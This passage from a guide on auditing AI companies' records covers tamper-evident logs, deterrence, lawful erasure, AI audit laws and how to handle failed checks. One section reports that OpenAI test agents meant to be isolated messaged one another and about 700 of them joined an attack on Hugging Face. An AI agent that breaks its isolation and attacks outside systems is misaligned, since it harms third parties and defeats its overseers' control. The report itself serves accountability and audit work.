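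Securities regulators can partly make up for this by examining firms and comparing a trade with the other party's records. An AI company that copied the rule could cheaply fix most of the problem by sending a nightly checkpoint of the trail to a witness.

### When the risk of being caught deters

Detection can also prevent tampering indirectly, if the company expects to lose more by tampering than it gains. Let *p* be the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain. If the company keeps the gain even when caught, the threat deters a company that cares only about money when

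*p* × *F* > *G*.

In the rollback of 7 May, the company replaces the record of the incident with one of routine maintenance. If this saves a contract worth $2 million in profit and the penalty for tampering is $10 million, the chance of being caught must be above 20 per cent to deter the company. Auditors who test one checkpoint in ten at random catch this rollback only 19 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty is $1.9 million, which is less than the profit saved.

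| Situation | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Gain | Does tampering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors test one checkpoint in ten | 19% | $1.9 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Auditors test every checkpoint | 100% | $10 million | $2 million | No |
| Nobody tests any checkpoint | 0% | $0 | $2 million | Yes |
| Auditors test every checkpoint, but the record would support a $30 million claim | 100% | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |

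Crosby and Wallach require every checkpoint to have a non-zero chance of an audit. That is enough for their definition of tamper-evidence but not for deterrence, which needs a chance above *G*/*F*, where *G* is the gain from tampering and *F* is the penalty if caught. Auditing more checkpoints is usually the easiest way to reach that threshold.

Even a billion-dollar penalty won't deter tampering if nobody checks for it. Deterrence depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught, so auditors who test only a sample of checkpoints shouldn't reveal in advance which ones they will skip.

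The case in the last row of the table is harder to fix. Suppose record 7 shows that engineers had warned of the fault, and injured customers could use it to claim $30 million. The company might then delete the record, knowing that the auditor will notice, because paying the $10 million fine instead of the claims would save it $20 million. A larger fixed fine would help only until an incident produced a record that would cost the company more than the fine.

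A regulator or court could instead presume that a missing incident record documented the worst plausible incident. This is harsh on a company whose software lost the record by accident, but the company can protect itself by depositing copies outside the company.

If an independent copy lets the auditor recover the contents whenever he detects the deletion, a company that gets caught pays both the penalty and the claim, $40 million in all. Deleting the record then lowers the company's expected cost only if the chance of being caught is below 75 per cent. If the regulator reads its copy whether or not the deletion is detected, the company gains nothing by deleting the record.

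An individual may weigh tampering differently from the company. The manager who approved deployment in record 4 could lose his job over it, while the company's shareholders would pay the fine. Locks and separate keys can stop him from tampering even when the penalty doesn't worry him.

Strong penalties for altering a log can also lead staff to write vaguer records, or none at all, because they know they can never remove what they write. The penalty for failing to record an incident therefore has to be at least as severe as the penalty for deleting the record.

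### Lawful erasure of a field

Sometimes a company has a duty to delete information from its records. Suppose record 7 describes the incident in enough detail to identify the customer it harmed. Data-protection law in the European Union and elsewhere may entitle the customer to have those details erased. If the company simply rewrites the record, the auditor can't distinguish the erasure from tampering.

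In Reilly's scheme, the log holds only a salted hash of each confidential field, so the company can erase the details without touching the log:

1. Destroy the field's value and salt in every copy under the company's control, including backups.
2. Add an erasure record to the log, with the number of the affected record, the names of the fields, the time and the legal basis, but nothing that identifies the customer.
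3. Leave the old hash where it is.

The example log would gain a ninth record, and all earlier checkpoints would remain valid. The auditor could still confirm that record 7 existed in May and that the rest of the record hadn't changed, but he could no longer find out what the erased field contained.

A dishonest company could use this procedure to destroy evidence. If it erases the "cause" field three weeks before an audit and cites a privacy request, the auditor should look for that request. Reilly's format has a separate record type for requests from people whose data the company holds, which notes the kind of request and how the company resolved it. The auditor can check that a matching entry predates the erasure, and ask why the cause of a software fault contained personal data. It would be safer if the company couldn't erase anything about an incident under investigation without an outsider's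 consent.

A company that secretly kept the value and salt could produce them later if they helped its case. Anyone who received them before the erasure can still prove what the field contained. Reilly acknowledges that contracts, not cryptography, have to govern those copies.

Independent copies make erasure harder, because an erasure request has to reach every copy. One solution is to encrypt each confidential field in the copies with its own key, and destroy the key when the law requires erasure. If only the company holds the key, it can make the regulator's copy of record 7 unreadable at any time. If the company and the regulator each hold the key, the contents remain readable until both have destroyed it.

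Reilly, who isn't writing as a lawyer, says he knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether the remaining hash satisfies the law. In the company's favour, nobody can recover the details from a properly salted hash once the salt is gone. But someone who kept the details and the salt could use the hash to confirm that the details are genuine, and the rest of the record may still point to the customer. He advises leaving fields that are likely to contain personal data out of the log and referring to an internal file instead. The company can then delete the file, but until it does, the auditor will have no hash to check the file against.

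### Deleting old records by agreement

Companies also delete records because of their age. Suppose that before the log begins, the example company and its regulator agree that the company may delete any record after two years unless the record reports an incident or a suspension. In April 2028, the company deletes records 1 to 4.

The auditor needs to know that the company deleted only what the agreement allowed. Crosby and Wallach's flags can show this if the company has marked incidents and suspensions as records to keep. When the auditor asks for record 2, the company instead supplies the hash and flag for records 1–4 as a group, and the hashes that connect this group to a checkpoint. The flag shows that the group contained no marked record.

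In this case the company has lawfully deleted the failed evaluation and the approval that followed it. A lawsuit about the May 2026 incident could still be going on. The agreement should therefore have protected failed safety evaluations and approvals as well, or counted the two years from the day the company withdrew the model.

The deletion also limits which checkpoints are still useful. The hash of the group 1–4 survives, so the auditor can still test the checkpoint of 27 March 2026, which covers six records. But an auditor who has only the 16 March checkpoint, which covers three records, can no longer test it because the company has discarded the separate hashes he would need. As a precaution, Crosby and Wallach suggest regularly asking for a consistency proof from each old checkpoint to a later one that everyone intends to keep.

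A hash chain has a similar limit. After the deletion, it begins with record 5, which stores e25d, the hash of record 4. The auditor can check every link after that, but he can't recompute e25d because record 4 is gone. Unless an outsider has held that hash since 2026, the company could have made up the starting point. The company should therefore give outsiders a signed statement before each deletion, with the date and hash at which the remaining log begins. For anything earlier, the auditor has to rely on checks made at the time and copies that outsiders kept. A customer with record 2 and its inclusion proof can still show that the evaluation failed.

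Old evidence can also become uncheckable if the hash function weakens. Reilly notes that companies ordinarily have to keep governance records for ten years, long enough for this to happen. When a company changes functions, he requires a bridging record that contains the last checkpoint under the old function and the first entry under the new one. The company signs this record and has it timestamped under both functions.

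The bridge connects the two parts of the log, but an auditor still has to check the older part with the old function. If somebody later learns how to construct a record that fits a given old hash, the company could replace record 2 without changing the old checkpoint or the bridge. To prevent this, the company should also hash all the old records with the new function and have the result timestamped while the old function is still secure. It can't do this for records it has already deleted, so the customer who kept record 2 would have to get a new timestamp for her own copy.

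## Carrying out the audit at an AI company: access, failed checks and the report

In December 2026, an auditor needs an AI company's consent to run these checks, and he can see only what his contract with the company allows. Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. The auditor should still know the new laws, because a company may copy their terms into the contract, and one of those terms could stop him from keeping a checkpoint.

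### What the laws say about records and audits

| Instrument | When it applies | Records | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | None in these articles |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | The audit report, kept while the model is in use and for five more years | Every year |
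| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must register by 2029 | Auditors keep reports and supporting documents for ten years | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework | None |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None specified | Promised, but not legally binding |

The EU's dates are later than originally planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The December 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules.

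New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles the Illinois law, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in it. An auditor can still check a company's records against the framework it publishes under the New York law. For example, if the framework promises a second evaluation before every release, the log should contain one for each release.

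### Whether Article 12 requires a tamper-evident log

The developer of Vaara argues in *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* that the EU's record-keeping rule requires records that an outsider can check without trusting the company. If he is right, most ordinary logs will not comply with the rule once it applies.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures, outside copies or the detection of changes,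 so a company could comply using a database that its administrators can edit.

The best argument for reading Article 12 more strictly is that it also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that someone can rewrite undetected provides little traceability. A regulator or standards body might adopt that view. Until then, an auditor who reports a missing hash chain as a breach of the article is giving his own opinion of what the law should require.

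Article 12 also covers less than a governance log does. It concerns events that a running system records automatically, so it wouldn't require the example company to log the manager's approval in record 4.

The retention rule is weak too. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs only to the extent that they control them. The minimum is six months, although the system's purpose or another law may require longer. If the rule had applied in 2026 and the example company had kept its logs only for the minimum period, it could have deleted those of 5 May in early November, and an auditor appointed in December could not have checked them.

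### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each year, these developers must hire a third party to check whether they comply with the act's section on safety frameworks, which requires them, among other things, to follow the framework they have published.

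The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different section of the law. A framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, so the auditor can ask about them, but a company could argue that an unreported incident is outside the audit. Before work starts, the contract should settle whether the audit covers unreported incidents.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the company may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Applied literally, these restrictions would prevent the auditor from comparing checkpoints, because the auditor couldn't take away the log's length and hash to check against next year's log. The company could then rewrite the entire log between visits undetected.

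The Act allows the restrictions in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. A checkpoint threatens none of these, provided the records it covers contain enough unpredictable data that nobody can guess them. The auditor should therefore ask for written permission to keep and share checkpoints, and treat a refusal as a finding.

The state's files would be good outside evidence. A developer has to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, and members of the public can send reports too. But the definition covers only certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so the state might never receive a report of an incident like the one in record 7. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law,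 so the auditor could ask the company to let the agency confirm how many reports it received and when.

The Act protects employees who work on these risks when they report concerns to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include the outside auditor, and employees may know this when he interviews them.

The Act's penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, hiding the incident saved a contract worth $2 million in profit, so a first fine would be too small to deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. The Act doesn't list altering a log as a violation, but it does penalise materially false statements about compliance, which might cover an altered record shown to an auditor. It also penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A company that wanted to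 be believed could therefore write nightly checkpoints and outside witnesses into its framework, so that skipping them would break the law.

### California's auditors and the White House accord

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a California law under which the state will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The law states that developers don't have to use one. If somebody later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives companies a reason to commission audits, but also to prefer easy ones.

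The companion law sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state law must register first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Mondaq adds that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, and that an order by Governor Gavin Newsom has moved the registry's opening up to 2027. If auditors store their checkpoints with the supporting documents they must keep for ten years, a later auditor may be able to get a checkpoint from a predecessor instead of from the company.

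Newsom also convened four experts, whose recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they propose the state require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. One would cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, so a company would have to commit to a dated account with less time to consider the wording. Another would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, whom an auditor would want to interview.

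None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The White House accord is a one-page voluntary document that President Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It describes internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as independent, how auditors should test, or whether anyone will publish the findings. An auditor can cite the accord when asking one of the six companies for access, but can't enforce it.

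### What to put in the access agreement

Since the auditor depends on a contract, he should negotiate these terms before he sees any records:

- a complete export from the first record, with the format used in each period;
- permission to keep checkpoints, hashes and signatures, and to compare them with those of other outsiders;
- permission to write directly to customers, cloud providers, witnesses and timestamping services;
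- private interviews with current staff, and a release from confidentiality for former staff;
- the raw results of any evaluation he chooses;
- a fixed fee, and the right to report a refusal;
- the right to publish his conclusion without the company's approval of the wording.

The company has legitimate secrets, and the auditor can agree to read most of them on site. The right to keep checkpoints should be the last term he gives up, because losing it would weaken every later audit, while the other refusals weaken only this year's.

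### The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in

In the closest real case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had attacked its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably done it during a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

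Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's incident log could therefore have had no entry for the attack on 17 July, even if the log was honest and perfectly preserved. An auditor who traced Hugging Face's announcement into the log would have found the omission.

METR studied what the agents did, not whether a company's governance records were original, but the same questions about evidence apply to its findings. A reader who relies on a count of messages needs to know who extracted them, whether the investigators could search for more, and whether anyone outside the company held a copy or a hash made at the time. If a company selects the messages, investigators can describe them accurately and still miss the important ones.

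Investigators can compare the activity on the victim's servers with the agents' messages from the same hours. Activity with no matching message suggests that records are missing. A company that tests agents could put their messages in a Merkle tree and deposit the top hash outside the company every hour. For a tree of 70,000 messages, an inclusion proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, so investigators could publish one with every message they quote.

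A court may eventually see more than any investigator who relies on the company's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged attacks. The state claims that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A judge can order a company to hand over records and punish it for destroying them, but will still need outside evidence to tell whether the records are original.

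### Assurance levels and deception

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level resembles the limited outside testing that companies already commission, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for developers of frontier AI. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the highest level, auditors check continuously, and their methods have to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

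An annual visit can't rule out deception in a governance log. To rule it out for record 5, the passed evaluation, the auditor would need checkpoints from the log's first day, hardware attestation of the test, and proof that the company hadn't hidden failed attempts elsewhere.

Proving that there were no hidden attempts is the hardest part, because the auditor must account for all the company's computing. Suppose the company used 10,000 chip-hours in March and the auditor can explain 9,600 of them. If one evaluation takes 20 chip-hours, the unexplained 400 leave room for twenty hidden attempts. The auditor would have to explain almost every chip-hour, and also make sure that the company hadn't rented chips under another name.

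The Illinois audit falls far short of this standard, and expecting a first audit to meet it would be unreasonable. But an auditor who has tested only an export and a few checkpoints shouldn't claim to have ruled out deception.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she wonders what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

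Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She would like companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. California's experts suggest that the state consider choosing which auditor does each evaluation.

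The National Law Review accepts that an auditor the company selects can still do a meaningful review. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, says that when audits are compulsory, companies tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements make it harder for companies to test just for show.

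Whether an audit should be compulsory depends partly on the auditor's job. An adviser who wants to improve a company's safety practices needs the staff's cooperation, and compulsion may reduce it. Someone checking whether eight records match an old checkpoint needs much less goodwill, so compulsory audits and state-appointed auditors suit this work better than they suit advice.

Illinois and SB 813 both forbid payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a clean report, but the company could still replace the auditor with a more agreeable one the next year. A five-year appointment that the company can't end early would remove most of that threat.

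More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking AI companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as internal safety staff, and to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. The groups could also compare checkpoints with one another, which would make a split view riskier for the company.

An auditor who hopes to be hired again could accept a poor excuse for a wrong hash, even though he can't make the hash correct. He should therefore decide before the audit what evidence he will require for each common excuse.

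### When a check fails

Most failed checks will probably have innocent causes. Ayer's list of 23 failures in certificate logs, for instance, includes no proven case of an operator rewriting its log. But a dishonest company will offer the same explanations as excuses, so the auditor has to test whether they are true.

Before he tells the company about the failure, he should do the following:

1. Save the export as he received it, hash it and have the hash timestamped. Otherwise, the company can claim that he damaged the file.
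2. Repeat the check on a fresh export with a second program.
3. Count the failures and look for what the affected records have in common.
4. Ask the company for a written explanation without revealing which outside evidence he holds.
5. Test the explanation against something the company couldn't have produced on its own after the failure came to light.

| Failed check | Likely innocent cause | What suggests tampering | What to demand next |
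|---|---|---|---|
| A record doesn't match its hash | Format mismatch: the auditor used the wrong rules for that period | One record fails and others from the same week pass | The format description an outsider received at the time |
| A signature is invalid | Key rotation: the company changed its signing key | An old record has a signature from a newer key | The notice of the change that customers or a regulator received |
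| A link or number is wrong | Migration to a new database | The break falls beside an incident or an approval | The export from before the migration |
| A record is unreadable or altered | Disk fault | The new text makes sense and helps the company | The disk's error reports and an independent copy |
| The log is shorter than an old checkpoint says | Somebody restored an old backup | The company can't or won't produce the missing records | The missing records and the restoration report |
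| Two checkpoints of one length disagree | A test system used the real key | Different audiences received them | Both complete logs |
| A daily timestamp is missing | Network outage | The timestamping service was working and the gap coincides with an incident | The service's own outage history |
| A customer's complaint isn't in the log | Staff judged that it wasn't an incident | They logged milder complaints of the same kind | The case file and the definition in force that day |

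A format mismatch is the easiest excuse to test. If every record from before a software update fails and every later one passes, the update is a likely cause. The auditor then repeats the calculation under the old rules and can close the matter if the result matches a checkpoint from that time.

After a **key rotation**, meaning a change of signing key, records signed earlier should still pass with the old key. Suppose the example company changed its key on 1 July. If record 2, dated 9 March, passes only with the new key, somebody signed it again after that key was created. If the company says it re-signed the whole log during the change, all the other records from before July should have new signatures too. The auditor can also ask for the old signatures, which a careful company would have kept.

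During a migration, software can change data unintentionally. For example, if the new database stores times in UTC, an approval given in Paris at half past midnight on 20 March will be dated 19 March. This conversion shifts every winter timestamp by one hour, so it can't explain an approval that moves by five days when the records around it do not.

A disk fault rarely changes one English word into another. In the usual encoding, "failed" and "passed" have the same length and differ in 11 bits, so a fault would have to flip exactly those 11 bits to turn one into the other. A record that stores the result as a single digit lacks this protection.

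The location of a fault is also evidence, but its strength depends on the size of the log. Suppose accidents are 100 times as common as tampering, an accident is equally likely to hit any record, and somebody who tampers always picks an embarrassing one. If *k* of the *n* records are embarrassing and the damaged record is one of them, the odds of tampering against accident are

(1/100) × (*n*/*k*).

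In a log of 400 records with four embarrassing ones, accident and tampering are equally likely. In the example log, with two embarrassing records out of eight, accident is still 25 times as likely as tampering. The assumed rate of tampering is a guess, but the comparison shows why an auditor shouldn't accuse a company merely because the damaged record is record 2. He needs the document in the last column of the table.

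If the company can't supply that document, the auditor should set a deadline and then report the explanation as the company's statement. He shouldn't write that a disk fault caused the failure when his only source is an employee's word.

### What the report must state

The Illinois Act requires an auditor's report to cover substantial compliance, material deviations, internal controls, the people involved, conflicts of interest, and the methods and information used. The lead auditor must sign it. According to Mondaq, a covered audit report under AB 1405 must also describe the audit's limitations. That description is the natural place to list tests the company refused. Neither list of requirements includes the earliest checkpoint, although nobody can judge a finding of "no changes" without it.

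In the example, a useful report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Period covered | 2 March to 12 October 2026 |
| First checkpoint held | Six records, received from the company on 27 March |
| Latest checkpoint held | Eight records, received from a witness on 12 October |
| Outside parties relied on | The witness, a timestamping authority and the cloud provider, with who pays each |
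| Failed checks | None in the hashes or signatures; two bursts of computing that the company hasn't explained |
| Tests refused | Letters to former employees |

The report should give the full hash of each checkpoint, so that a later auditor can use it. It should also state whether the auditor received each piece of evidence from the company or from somebody else.

If the company refuses a test, the auditor should limit his conclusion to what he could check. An auditor who wasn't allowed to contact customers can still report on changes to the log, but he has little basis for an opinion on whether incidents are missing from it. Financial auditors can formally decline to give an opinion when they lack enough evidence, and an auditor of AI records should feel free to do the same for any part of the company's claim.

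The conclusion itself needs exact wording. "We found no evidence of tampering" sounds reassuring, but an auditor who held no earlier checkpoint could truthfully write it about a log that the company had invented the week before. In the example, he could write:

> Records 1 to 6 are the same as those the company committed to on 27 March 2026. A witness holds a checkpoint that also covers records 7 and 8, and the log matches it. We can't say whether the company changed any record before the first checkpoint that covers it. The cloud provider's bills are consistent with the evaluations in records 2 and 5, but they also show similar activity on 13 and 18 March, which the company hasn't explained. The company refused to let us contact former employees, and we give no opinion on whether it recorded every incident.

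If the auditor also has to decide whether the company "substantially complied" with the Illinois law, that opinion belongs in a separate paragraph of the report. A company can comply with a framework that didn't commit it to keeping a trustworthy log, and a reader could otherwise mistake the legal finding for a technical one.

In Illinois, the developer makes its own redactions to the report, publishes it and sends the state a redacted copy. It has to describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The auditor can protect his work by hashing the signed original, having the hash timestamped and publishing the hash on the day he delivers the report. If he treats each section like a confidential field in Reilly's scheme, readers can also check that the company hasn't changed the sections it left visible.
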